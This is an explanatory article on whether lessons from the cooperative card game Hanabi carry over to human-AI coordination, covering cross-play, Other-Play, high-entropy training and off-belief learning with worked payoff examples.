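# Whether lessons from Hanabi generalize to real-world human-AI coordination

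## What is Hanabi, and what would it mean for its lessons to carry over?

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which each player can see everyone's cards except their own. Antoine Bauza designed it, and in 2013 it won the Spiel des Jahres, the most prestigious board game prize. In 2019 researchers at DeepMind and Google Brain proposed it as a test for artificial intelligence, and it has since become the main way to check whether a program can cooperate with a partner it has never met. Researchers hope that what they learn from Hanabi will also hold when a robot, a driverless car or a software assistant has to work with people who took no part in its training. Whether it does is disputed, and the answer depends heavily on what one takes the lessons to be.

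### The rules

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Each player holds five cards in a game with two or three players, and four cards in a larger game. The team tries to build five stacks, one per colour, each in order from 1 to 5.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. If a played card is next in its colour's sequence, it goes onto that colour's stack. Otherwise the card is lost, and the team loses one of its three lives. To give a hint, a player picks a colour or rank that appears in one teammate's hand and must truthfully point out every card there that matches it. Each hint uses one of eight information tokens. The team gets a token back by discarding a card or completing a stack.

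The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or one round after someone draws the last card. The team scores one point for each card on the stacks, for a maximum of 25, but scores zero if it lost its third life.

Hints are scarce by design. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, the paper that proposed the game as a benchmark, calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. There are 25 cards to play, each with a colour and a rank. A single hint seldom identifies both, because, as *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (2021) points out, it can do so only when the state of the game has already ruled out the alternatives. Players who want a high score therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. If a teammate tells you that one of your cards is red, you don't know its rank, but you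 can infer that you can probably play it, because your teammate would otherwise have little reason to use a hint on that card now.

### Partners and strangers

A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing an action given what it has seen. A *convention* is a shared pattern of behaviour that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates conventions with a hint that a card is green. The colour is grounded information, meaning it is true whoever gives the hint. If the partners have settled on naming a colour only when the card is playable, "green" also means "playable", but only between them.

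The standard formal model of such a game is the Dec-POMDP, short for decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. It specifies the possible states, the actions available to each player, how those actions change the state, what each player observes (never the full state), and a single reward shared by the whole team.

*Self-play* (SP) means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. *Cross-play* (XP) means testing it with partners that were trained separately. Write J(a, b) for the expected score when policy a takes the first seat and policy b the second. Two training runs, A and B, each produce a policy for both seats. Run A's self-play score is J(A₁, A₂). The cross-play score of the two runs averages over who sits where:

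XP = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ]

The *SP-XP gap* is the score lost when agents trained separately replace the partners an agent trained with.

Two research problems address that gap. One is *zero-shot coordination* (ZSC), which Hu, Lerer and colleagues posed in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). Several designers each build an agent for cooperative problems they do not yet know. They may agree beforehand only on a learning rule, and they cannot confer about any particular problem. The task is to find a rule that leads independently trained agents to cooperate the first time they meet. The other problem, *ad hoc teamwork*, is older and broader. It involves cooperating with unfamiliar partners, who may be people or agents built by any method. Work on ad hoc teamwork usually lets the agent learn about its partners as they interact, whereas a zero-shot agent arrives with a fixed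 policy.

A human is an ad hoc partner because people have not agreed to use the designers' learning rule. Zero-shot coordination researchers treat independently trained agents as a stand-in for people who reason independently, a hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

### The cat, the dog and the light

A much smaller game, which Hu and colleagues devised for their 2021 paper, shows the difficulty in numbers. The payoffs here come from *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025). Alice sees a pet, which is a cat or a dog with equal probability, but Bob cannot see it. Alice can signal "on" or "off" with a light without losing points, give up 3 points to reveal the pet to Bob, or bail out, which ends the game with 1 point for the team. If the game continues, Bob can also bail out for 1 point, or he can guess the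 pet. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

The table gives the team's score for each pairing, on the assumption that any Bob who sees the pet names it correctly.

| | Bob reads "on" as cat | Bob reads "on" as dog | Bob bails out if he sees only a light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice signals "on" for cat | 10 | −10 | 1 |
| Alice signals "on" for dog | −10 | 10 | 1 |
| Alice reveals the pet | 7 | 7 | 7 |
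| Alice bails out | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play converges on one of the two light conventions because they earn the highest possible score, 10. Nothing in the game favours either convention, so about half of all training runs will settle on each. Every run then scores 10 with itself. Two runs with the same convention also score 10 together, but two with different conventions score −10, so the average cross-play score across a large population is 0. Agents that reveal the pet instead score 7, both with themselves and with each other. Their self-play score is 3 points lower, but it equals their cross-play score.

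Alice's choice thus depends on how sure she is of Bob. If she thinks he will read the light her way with probability p, signalling is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), and this exceeds 7 only when p is above 0.85. With an old partner she may well be that confident. With a stranger she has no grounds for going above one half, and the expensive, literal act is the better one. (In the original version revealing costs 5, so the safe score is 5 and the threshold 0.75. Later papers use both versions.)

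### What the 2019 proposal claimed

Bard and colleagues argued that Hanabi emphasizes theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and intend. They observed that even beginners signal playable cards in their first game and confidently play cards they can only partly identify. They also believed that techniques for this sort of reasoning would be crucial both in Hanabi and in broader collaboration, especially with human partners.

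They set two challenges. The first was to reach a high score in self-play. The second, which they called ad hoc team play, was to do well with unknown teammates after watching ten games those teammates had played among themselves.

Their first test of the second challenge was simpler than that protocol. They took the ten best two-player agents from a set of independent training runs, added one agent of a different design, and had them play in every pairing for 1,000 games each. None of the agents used sample games, so the test, which would now be called cross-play, measured only whether fixed policies worked well together. *A Cooperative Benchmark*, the announcement on co-author Marc Bellemare's website, reports that agents that scored over 23 points with their training partners averaged 2 or 3 in new teams. A simple hand-coded strategy that gives hints at random averages 5.1.

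In one of the paper's examples of what went wrong, one agent used colour hints to tell its partner that the fourth card in the partner's hand could probably be discarded, while another used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play. When these two agents play together, one can take a hint to mean "discard this card" while the other takes it as an instruction to play a card. The paper also reports that SmartBot, a hand-written program, crashed when paired with the learned agents because they made moves that its rules assumed no player would make.

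Some of the fall from 23 to 2 reflects the scoring rule. A team that loses its third life scores zero, however many cards it has already played, whereas much of the earlier Hanabi research counted those cards. Bard and colleagues thought this choice considerably affected scores with unfamiliar partners. Independent training also did not always produce clashing conventions. Separate runs of the other design, Rainbow, ended up with nearly identical strategies, perhaps because those agents remembered only the last action and so had little room to invent anything elaborate.

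All this is history. Self-play agents of 2019 failed with strangers, and Forkel and colleagues have since reported nearly perfect cross-play in two-player Hanabi.

### Four things that could carry over

A lesson from Hanabi might be a diagnosis of failure, a training method, a trained skill or a way of testing. Evidence that one of these generalises can be quite weak evidence that another does.

The diagnosis is that self-play rewards private conventions that strangers cannot read. Cat and Dog shows that this requires only two equally good codes and no way to agree on one, so it could plainly occur in settings without cards, long games or sophisticated agents. But a gap between self-play and cross-play doesn't by itself show that private conventions caused a particular failure. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes incompatible conventions from two other causes: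 training runs that got stuck at a poor strategy, and policies that break down in situations that didn't come up in training.

A training method carries over if designers can run it afresh on a new problem and get agents that cooperate. Zero-shot coordination aims for this kind of success. But the method may depend on things the new problem doesn't supply, or on features of the old problem that nobody thought to mention. In Cat and Dog, for example, Forkel and colleagues use high-entropy training, which is ordinary self-play with an unusually large bonus for random action, after which the agent always takes its likeliest action. When revealing the pet takes 3 points off the score, a large enough bonus leads separately trained agents to the safe 7. They then changed only that deduction, raising it to 8. Revealing was still the best safe policy, worth 2 points, but the method no longer found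 it. A bonus large enough to eliminate the light conventions also made Bob unreliable after he had seen the pet, so Alice learned to bail out for 1 point.

A trained skill would be the finished policy, applied to a different task. We should expect little transfer of this kind. A two-player Hanabi agent chooses among 20 moves, all of them about cards, and has no output that could steer a car. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) report in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that models trained to cooperate on a single task do not generalise to new tasks, even highly similar ones. The 2019 proposal did not promise such transfer, so showing that Hanabi agents are useless outside Hanabi would not count against it.

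Cross-play is an easy test to run because it needs no human volunteers. Gessler and colleagues defend it by arguing that if different runs of one method struggle with each other, they are unlikely to succeed with other unknown agents, let alone with people. Agents that fail cross-play are therefore poor candidates for human partners, but passing doesn't show that agents can work with people, because agents from the same method could pass by sharing habits that no person has.

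### The case against Hanabi

People doubt that results from Hanabi will apply to real-world human-AI coordination because the game has fully known rules, discrete actions, interchangeable colours, a fixed scoring rule, and no natural language.

*Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) argues that zero-shot coordination relies on an assumption that holds in Hanabi but not in most real settings. The assumption is that the problem is common knowledge, meaning that every agent knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. For agents that learn in simulation, this amounts to every designer having an identical copy of the simulator. The paper gives the example of rescue robots from different manufacturers working after an earthquake, each with slightly different sensors and a slightly different picture of the scene.

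Hanabi's rules make its actions discrete. *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination* (2022) counts 20 moves for a player with five cards: play or discard any of the five, or hint at one of five colours or five ranks. Players also take turns, and everyone sees each move. By contrast, a person handing over a tool chooses an angle, a speed and a moment while the partner is also moving.

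*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) makes the complaint about colours. Swapping red and blue throughout a game of Hanabi changes nothing of substance. The paper calls such swaps the game's dominant symmetry, and says that an agent that ignores the difference between colours will already avoid most of the conventions that vary from one training run to the next. Other problems have symmetries that are harder to list, or several kinds at once. The paper also objects that Hanabi's hints are truthful by rule and that a player's uncertainty always concerns a few fixed slots in a hand, so agents never have to doubt a message or keep track of things that move.

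Hanabi's rules also fix the score, which gives every player the same goal and a known way to measure it. In practice, people's goals may vary more. Bard and colleagues noticed that human players online often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which does not maximise their average score. A program that does better on one of these aims can do worse on the other. In two-player games, SmartBot averaged 22.99 points and got a perfect score 29.6% of the time, while FireFlower, which was written to maximise the chance of a perfect game, averaged 22.56 points and got a perfect score 52.6% of the time. Which program is the better partner depends on whether the other player prefers a high average or a perfect game.

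On language, the closest thing to published criticism is *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents built on large language models. It points out that a description in words gives agents another way to coordinate, through what the words mean, and that agents trained by reinforcement learning (by trial, error and reward) have found this hard to use. Hanabi offers little of this, which is partly deliberate. Hu and colleagues (2020) defined zero-shot coordination to exclude shared associations, such as those that might lead two friends who lose each other in New York to head for the same landmark because it means something to each of them. Bard and colleagues nevertheless saw a link to ordinary speech, where listeners also work out what a speaker meant from what the speaker chose to say.

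Most research on zero-shot coordination has used Hanabi for evaluation, and Gessler and colleagues warn that the field risks overfitting to it by tuning its methods to one game's peculiarities. They add that training on Hanabi takes a lot of compute, that its complexity makes agents hard to interpret, that it offers only one complex setting, and that it is disconnected from real-world tasks. Gessler and colleagues were introducing a simulated kitchen as a rival benchmark, and Ruhdorfer and colleagues were introducing another card game, so both groups had an interest in finding fault with Hanabi. Jakob Foerster, second author of the 2019 proposal, also co-authored all four of these critical papers.

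Opinion on Hanabi is divided even within single research groups. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) calls the game "a solid testbed for evaluating human-AI coordination", and it shares five authors with *OvercookedV2*, published the same year. The two positions are compatible if Hanabi is good for some purposes and overused for others. Overfitting is mainly a worry about training methods, which researchers have spent years adjusting to Hanabi. That worry applies less to the diagnosis of private conventions, which came from the first cross-play test, before anyone had a method to adjust.

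## Do the methods work only because card colours are interchangeable?

Ruhdorfer and colleagues object that a method can do well in Hanabi just by treating all the colours alike. If they are right, the best methods may help little in a task where nothing is interchangeable. The objection seems to apply to Other-Play, which needs a list of the game's symmetries before training. It applies much less to later methods, and even the experiments with Other-Play suggest that the colours explain only part of the coordination problem.

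### What a symmetry is

Take the complete record of a Hanabi game and swap "red" and "blue" throughout, in the deck, the hints and the stacks. The new record describes a legal game with the same score, and the shuffle was just as likely to produce it. A *symmetry* is a relabelling with this property. Formally, let φ be a one-to-one renaming of the states, actions and observations of a Dec-POMDP. Write P for the probability of moving from one state to the next, and R for the reward. Then φ is a symmetry if, for every state s, joint action a and next state s′,

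P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

R(φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s, a)

and if the same holds for the chances of each observation. Five colours can trade names in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, counting the one that leaves every colour alone. The ranks can't trade places, because the deck has three 1s of each colour and only one 5, and the stacks have to go upwards.

Policies can be relabelled too. Suppose a policy π uses a red hint to mean "discard your fourth card" and a blue hint to mean "play your first". Swapping the colours gives another policy, φ(π), with the two meanings exchanged. Both policies earn the same score in self-play, so training doesn't favour either, but players using different ones would misread each other's hints. Other policies, such as "name a card's colour when the card is playable", stay the same however the colours are relabelled. Researchers call these policies *symmetry-equivariant*.

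### Other-Play, step by step

Hu and colleagues introduced Other-Play in the 2020 paper that posed zero-shot coordination. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J(π¹, π²). Other-Play looks for the pair with the highest

J_OP(π) = average over all φ in Φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

where Φ is the list of symmetries. The agent thus prepares for a partner who follows the same strategy but may have settled every arbitrary choice differently. Training goes as follows:

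1. At the start of each game, the program draws a random relabelling from Φ for each player.
2. Each player sees the game through its own relabelling, and the program translates its moves back into the real game.
3. The learning algorithm updates the policy on the resulting score, as it would in self-play.
4. After training, the program drops the relabellings.

If Alice tries to use red hints to mean "discard your fourth card", Bob sees a random colour and learns nothing from it. But he can still understand her when she names a colour because the card is playable, since the program has relabelled his stacks in the same way as the hint.

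A one-move game shows the arithmetic. Two players choose an action at the same time, and the team scores:

| | Partner: first | Partner: second | Partner: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Second** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Third** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play settles on "both first" or "both second", each worth 2. The game's only non-trivial symmetry swaps the first two actions. Under Other-Play, the partner's "first" therefore becomes "second" half the time, so "both first" is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0, as is "both second". "Both third" scores 1 under either labelling, and no policy can do better.

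Sometimes the safe choice gives up very little reward. Hu and colleagues imagine ten levers, nine of which give 1 point if both players pull the same one, while the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play always settles on a 1-point lever, but two strangers who each pick one of the nine will match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Other-Play picks the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that differs from the rest.

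For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the 120 colour swaps as Φ and added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder, then the leading way to train agents for the game. They trained twelve agents with each method, varying the network and the random seed. Other-Play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, while self-play scores hardly changed (23.97 against 23.93). They also tested an extra training task, in which the agent predicts whether its own cards are currently playable, discardable or neither. This raised cross-play to 17.65 without Other-Play and to 22.07 with it. These scores are dated as of 2026, but they show that the prediction task, which has nothing to do with swapping colours, helped more on its own than Other-Play did.

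Another clue came from the agents that still failed, one of which used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping the colours does not change that convention, and a stranger could not guess it.

### When nobody can list the symmetries

Hu and colleagues assumed that the algorithm is given Φ, and they left finding it to later work. Anyone who has read the rules of Hanabi can list its symmetries, but finding symmetries is hard in general. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, note that finding the symmetries of a Dec-POMDP is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their nodes. Nobody knows an algorithm for this that is fast in every case.

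Real tasks are also full of near-symmetries. Two robots that meet in a corridor can each swerve left or right, and they crash if their choices are incompatible. If there is a door on one side, or one robot is carrying a box on its left arm, the mirror image is no longer quite the same situation. A strict list of symmetries would then be empty, and with an empty list Other-Play is just self-play. Changing one of the 2s in the one-move game to 2.01 likewise removes the exact symmetry, but a learner that initially favours the slightly worse action can still get stuck on it, and two separately trained agents can still score −2.

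Even a complete list may not be enough, as Treutlein and colleagues show with a game of two levers and two rounds. In each round both players pull a lever, and the team gains 1 point if they match and loses 1 if they don't. After the first round, each player sees what the other pulled. The levers are interchangeable, so under Other-Play the players have a 50% chance of matching in the first round, which is worth 0 on average. If they match, they can both repeat their lever in the second round or both switch to the other one. Either plan wins the second round after a match and is worth 0.5 on average over the whole game.

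No relabelling of the levers turns "repeat" into "switch", so Other-Play rates the two plans equally and cannot choose between them. A repeater paired with a switcher fails in the second round exactly when they succeeded in the first, and the pair averages −0.5. In the experiments, about half of the Other-Play runs learned to repeat and the rest learned to switch. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this defect, rather than imperfect training, may explain the roughly eight points that Other-Play's Hanabi agents lost with unfamiliar partners.

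Treutlein and colleagues offer a repair in which each designer trains up to 32 policies, ranks them with the same arbitrary scoring function, and keeps the top-ranked one. The scoring function is a randomly initialised neural network whose seed all the designers share. They prove that breaking ties consistently in this way is optimal for the problem as they had formalised it. They then reject it as a solution to zero-shot coordination, because zero-shot coordination rules out arbitrary agreements made in advance. They conclude that the problem should be restated to let designers share high-level ideas, but not seeds, parameters or code.

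### Learning the relabellings

*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the definition of a symmetry. A relabelling no longer has to preserve the rules, but only to turn the policies that score best in self-play into other policies that score equally well. (The paper applies this test to slightly random versions of the policies, so that a relabelling also has to make sense in situations that good players seldom reach.) Every true symmetry passes, and so do some other relabellings. In one of the paper's small examples, two ways of coordinating earn the same total by different routes. Swapping them turns one best policy into the other, but it isn't a true symmetry because it changes the course of the game.

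Relabellings of this sort can be learned from play. For Hanabi, Muglich and colleagues simulated five independent designers, each of whom trained six policies by self-play. Each designer then picked 64 pairs of moves at random. For each pair, the designer swapped the two moves and trained a neural network to relabel what the agent sees, so that the six policies would keep their scores despite the swap. The 11 relabellings that preserved the score best took the place of Φ in Other-Play. The comparison came out like this:

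| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| Other-Play with all 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Other-Play with 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 |

These results count heavily against the complaint about colours. Agents that had trained against every possible recolouring still lost nearly two thirds of their points with unfamiliar partners. Muglich and colleagues also made agents treat all colours alike at test time by averaging each policy over all 120 relabellings. For the agents in the middle row, this raised the median cross-play score only from 8.14 to 8.70. So an agent can treat all colours alike and still play in ways that an unfamiliar partner can't interpret. The importance of colour does seem to depend on the underlying algorithm, since Hu and colleagues had gained almost 13 points by using the same 120 relabellings.

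The learned version has limits of its own. It depends heavily on which policies the designer starts from, and each search ran for more than two billion game steps. It also considers only one-to-one relabellings of moves and observations, none of which turns "repeat" into "switch", so it fails in the two-lever game just as Other-Play does. (With three levers the tie disappears. After a match, repeating is the only plan that singles out one lever, and after a mismatch there is exactly one lever that neither player has pulled.)

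### A bigger bonus for randomness

High-entropy training needs no list, learned or otherwise. Forkel and Foerster (2025), in *Entropy is all you need for Inter-Seed Cross-Play in Hanabi*, an early version of the high-entropy paper by Forkel and colleagues, took a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called independent PPO and changed little except one number. The algorithm already pays agents a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how random their choices are:

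H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

Entropy is zero when the agent always does the same thing, and highest when all its actions are equally likely. A coefficient α sets the size of the bonus. Forkel and Foerster raised it from the usual 0.01 to 0.05.

Private conventions reinforce themselves. Once Bob leans slightly towards reading red as "discard", Alice gains by using red that way, which gives Bob a reason to lean further. The entropy bonus pushes both of them back towards indifference, and if it is large enough, the tendency disappears before it can grow.

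An agent that acts half at random plays Hanabi badly, of course. But when training comes to rest, the probability of each action follows a simple rule:

π(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a) / α)

Here Q(a) is the agent's expected score after action a if everyone keeps playing in this noisy way. A larger α flattens the probabilities but keeps their order, so the most likely action is always the one with the highest Q. If the agent then always takes that action, its choices are no longer noisy, but they still follow the ranking calculated for noisy play.

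The one-move game from earlier shows both effects. At α = 1.2 the rule has a single solution, in which each player chooses the third action 44% of the time and each of the others 28%. Players who chose at random with these probabilities would average 0.69. If they always take the most likely action instead, they score 1, the same as under Other-Play. At α = 1.0 the bonus is too weak, and each run drifts towards either the first or the second action until that action is the most likely. Players from separate runs can then fail to coordinate again.

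### The theorem and its erratum

In the expanded paper, Forkel, Foerster and their later co-authors prove a similar result for every Dec-POMDP. Suppose the policy is a table with a separate entry for every action in every situation an agent can distinguish. Then, for each α above some finite threshold, training converges to a single policy from any starting point, and that policy is symmetry-equivariant.

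The last part follows from the others. Relabelling the game by a symmetry changes nothing that affects the learning rule, so it must map any resting point to a resting point. If there is only one, the relabelling must map it to itself. This holds even if nobody knows what the symmetries are. Training above the threshold would also lead every run to the same policy in a game with no symmetries at all, which is the best theoretical reason to think that the method doesn't depend on Hanabi's colours being interchangeable.

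But the theorem guarantees only agreement, which can be worthless. It doesn't guarantee that the threshold is low enough for agents to learn anything useful, or that the most likely actions at the resting point make up a good policy. It also covers only tables, whereas Hanabi agents use neural networks, and it assumes that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version extended the result to steps of ordinary size based on noisy estimates, which is closer to practice. An erratum has since reported a mistake in that part of the proof that remains unrepaired, leaving the claim as a conjecture.

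Independent PPO uses the standard entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for acting randomly in the situations it meets, but not for steering towards situations that allow more randomness. A bonus that also rewarded such steering could encourage private conventions. Suppose that scoring 2 in the one-move game led to an extra round with ten meaningless actions. An agent rewarded for future entropy would try to reach that round, so a bigger bonus would strengthen its incentive to use a private convention.

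### The Hanabi scores

In Hanabi the change had a large effect. Forkel and Foerster report these averages, for agents that take their likeliest action:

| Players | α | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 24.09 | 0.32 |
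| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With a different network design, cross-play among five players reached 23.59. The authors chose 0.05 by comparing cross-play scores, then trained new agents at that setting so that a lucky batch would not inflate the result. Each row is still based on only four or five training runs.

The low-entropy baseline is less reliable than it looks in the table. In an appendix, two-player agents with α = 0.01 averaged 22.78 in cross-play, over seven points more than in the main results. Raising the entropy coefficient α is also not enough by itself, because the result depends on a second setting, λ, which controls how much the algorithm relies on its own running estimate of the score rather than on the scores from actual games. With α at 0.05, cross-play was 24.48 at λ = 0.9, but 16.18 at 0.8 and 14.96 at 1.0. The authors suggest that an inaccurate estimate can favour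 one colour over another and so bring back the arbitrary choices that the entropy bonus is meant to remove.

### Where the recipe fails

The formula for the resting point explains why the recipe works in Cat and Dog when the penalty for revealing the pet is 3 points but not when it is 8. Forkel and Foerster found that at α = 8.1, neither Alice nor Bob still favoured a light code. At that setting, a Bob who has seen the pet names it correctly about 71% of the time, bails out 23% of the time and guesses wrong 6% of the time, which earns 6.7 points on average. After the 3-point penalty, revealing the pet is worth 3.7 points to Alice, well above the 1 point she gets for bailing out, but after the 8-point penalty it is worth −1.3, so she bails out instead.

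Lowering α doesn't help when the penalty for revealing is 8. Bob is reliable enough for Alice to prefer revealing only if α is below about 4, but the light codes persist until α reaches about 8, so no value of α eliminates the codes while keeping Bob reliable enough. When the penalty is 3, Alice prefers revealing until α is about 17, which leaves a wide range of settings that work.

The paper's second example is a game in which two players score 3 if both choose the first action, 3 if both choose the second, 2 if both choose the third, and nothing otherwise. The best symmetric policy is for both to choose the third. But against a nearly random partner, the first and second actions are each worth about 1, and the third only about 0.67. High-entropy training therefore ranks the first two equally at the top, so the players pick between them at random and average 1.5. Other-Play would have found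 the third action, which scores 2. High-entropy training respects a game's symmetries, but it doesn't always find the best symmetric policy.

The two-lever game poses a different problem, because "repeat" and "switch" are equally good after a match. By the reasoning behind the theorem, a large bonus leaves the agents indifferent between them. This removes any private convention they could clash over but leaves them without a plan, and on average they score 0, where a pair of repeaters would score 0.5. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) argues more generally that removing arbitrary conventions does not settle what agents should coordinate around when several options remain equivalent. It proposes using what both agents are paying attention to as a signal from within the game.

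### One setting against years of special methods

Researchers had spent five years designing algorithms for cross-play in Hanabi, and the best two-player score, 24.30, came from a variant of off-belief learning. A standard algorithm with a larger bonus then scored 24.45.

Part of the explanation is that people were tuning for self-play. With two players, self-play scores are only 0.03 points higher at α = 0.01 than at 0.05. Anyone who chose settings by those scores would have picked 0.01, which has much worse cross-play, and then concluded that the algorithm could not cooperate with strangers. Forkel and Foerster now recommend also measuring cross-play and trying a much wider range of entropy coefficients than usual.

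Implementation also affects scores a good deal. The published three-player score for off-belief learning was 23.02, but the high-entropy paper's reimplementation reached 24.47, which is between the scores of that paper's two high-entropy networks (24.28 and 24.55). Plain self-play with independent PPO has scored 4.02, 15.45 and 22.78 in two-player cross-play, depending on the paper, the settings and the batch of runs. Differences of this size make it hard to say how much of any method's past advantage came from its central idea. They also raise a doubt about cross-play as a test, because it normally pairs agents that share all their code. However, agents with different values of α cooperated almost perfectly in two-player Hanabi when both values were high enough and close together. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (August 2026) examines how well the methods withstand wider differences in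 implementation.

The result suggests that Hanabi is forgiving in a way that has little to do with colours. Its players can give up private codes and lose almost nothing. In the two-player game, the best cross-play score is within a tenth of a point of the best self-play score. Forkel and Foerster's intuition is that high-entropy training does well when the best symmetric policy is nearly as good as the best policy of any kind. In Cat and Dog, giving up private codes lost 3 points out of 10 in the version where the training worked and 8 out of 10 in the version where it failed. In Yōkai, another card game, Forkel and Foerster could close the gap between self-play and cross-play only with an entropy bonus so large that the agents hardly learned to play. Other tasks may resemble Hanabi or the second version of Cat and Dog, and a designer has no obvious way to tell which in advance. A designer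 can instead train several agents at several settings and test how well they work together, but this requires an accurate simulator of the task.

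## How much do the methods rely on everyone knowing the same rules?

In the Hanabi experiments, agents paired with unfamiliar partners had all trained on exactly the same game. They might interpret a red hint differently, but they all trained with the same number of red cards in the deck. Anwar and colleagues object that people who build agents for real tasks will seldom agree so precisely on what the task is. They are right that the methods' guarantees depend on this agreement. How much worse agents do without it depends on the task, especially on whether they can notice the disagreement and correct it.

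### Knowing the rules, sharing them and simulating them

Two players can both know the rules of a game without having common knowledge of them. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (2026) illustrates the difference with the story of the emperor's new clothes. Everyone in the crowd could see that the emperor was naked, but this became common knowledge only when a child said it aloud.

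A sensible player may act differently if she is unsure whether her partner knows the rules. Suppose Alice and Bob both know the rules of Cat and Dog, but Alice thinks Bob knows them only with probability q and will otherwise guess at random. Revealing the pet, which loses 3 points, then has an expected value of 10q − 3 for her. If q is below 0.4, she does better to bail out for 1 point, even though Bob would have named the pet correctly.

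The methods also require a simulator. Hanabi's rules describe the game completely, so anyone who knows them can write a program that simulates it, and Bard and colleagues' version takes about 0.1 milliseconds per turn. A highway code doesn't describe how cyclists behave in the rain, so knowing it isn't enough to simulate a street. A simulator can also supply too much information. *Cognition to Control* (2026), a study of humanoid robots that carry loads together with people, warns that a policy trained with a simulated teammate can come to depend on details that exist only in the simulator, whereas the robot has to observe a real person through physical measurements.

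Zero-shot coordination does tolerate some differences between designers. In Treutlein and colleagues' formal version, the designers get the same problem under different labels, so one may call "lever 1" what another calls "lever 7". Their code can differ too. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained Other-Play agents for the card game Yōkai with 22 implementations, which differed in the type of network, the learning-rate schedule and similar details. They discarded the 11 whose agents averaged below 5 points even in self-play. With the other 11, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one. But all of these agents trained in the same simulator, so the experiment did not test designers whose models of the task differ.

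### Off-belief learning

In self-play, agents learn to interpret each other's past moves in the light of how their partners actually play. Off-belief learning (OBL), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, breaks this link. An agent interprets past moves as if a fixed *reference policy* had chosen them, but expects everyone to play well from now on. The reference policy, π₀, usually moves at random. To train a new policy, π₁, for two-player Hanabi, a designer does the following:

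1. Copies of π₀ play a large number of games with each other.
2. From these games, a neural network called the belief model learns to predict a player's own hand from what that player has seen.
3. Training of π₁ then begins. Before each move, the program draws a hand for the player from the belief model. This gives a fictitious state of the game, which fits what the player has seen but may differ from the real state.
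4. The program makes the player's move in the fictitious state, lets the partner reply there according to the current π₁, and updates the policy on the result. It also makes the move in the real game, so that play continues.

In symbols, let h be everything a player has seen so far, and let B₀(s | h) be the probability that the true state is s if everyone has followed π₀ until now. The value of an action a is

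Q(a | h) = Σₛ B₀(s | h) × [expected score if the player takes a in s and everyone then follows π₁]

and π₁ chooses a with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a | h) / T), where T is a small constant.

Hu and colleagues prove that only one policy satisfies this description for a given π₀ and T. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. Nobody acts after the last move, so its value depends only on the rules and on B₀, which the designer fixes in advance. The policy for the last move determines the values for the move before it, and so on back to the start. The result doesn't depend on habits that two agents have picked up together, so separate training runs should produce the same policy.

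This argument requires players to take turns. If two players act at the same time and score 1 for matching, neither has a past move to interpret, and off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest putting simultaneous moves in an order and hiding the earlier move until both players have acted. The later player then assumes that the earlier one followed π₀. But a different order can lead to a different policy, so the designers would also have to agree on the order.

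### Cat and Dog with off-belief learning

Suppose Bob sees that the light is on. Both pets were equally likely beforehand, so by Bayes' rule

P(cat | on) = P(on | cat) / [P(on | cat) + P(on | dog)]

A random Alice turns the light on equally often for a cat and for a dog, so Bob's guess has a ½ chance of being right. Guessing is therefore worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0, and Bob prefers to bail out for 1 point. If Alice reveals the pet instead, Bob can see it for himself, whatever her reason for revealing it. Alice can work this out in advance. Signalling and bailing out are each worth 1 point to her, and revealing is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so she reveals. Hu and colleagues trained ten agents on the original version, in which revealing takes 5 points off the score. The agents learned to reveal and scored 5 both with themselves and with each other.

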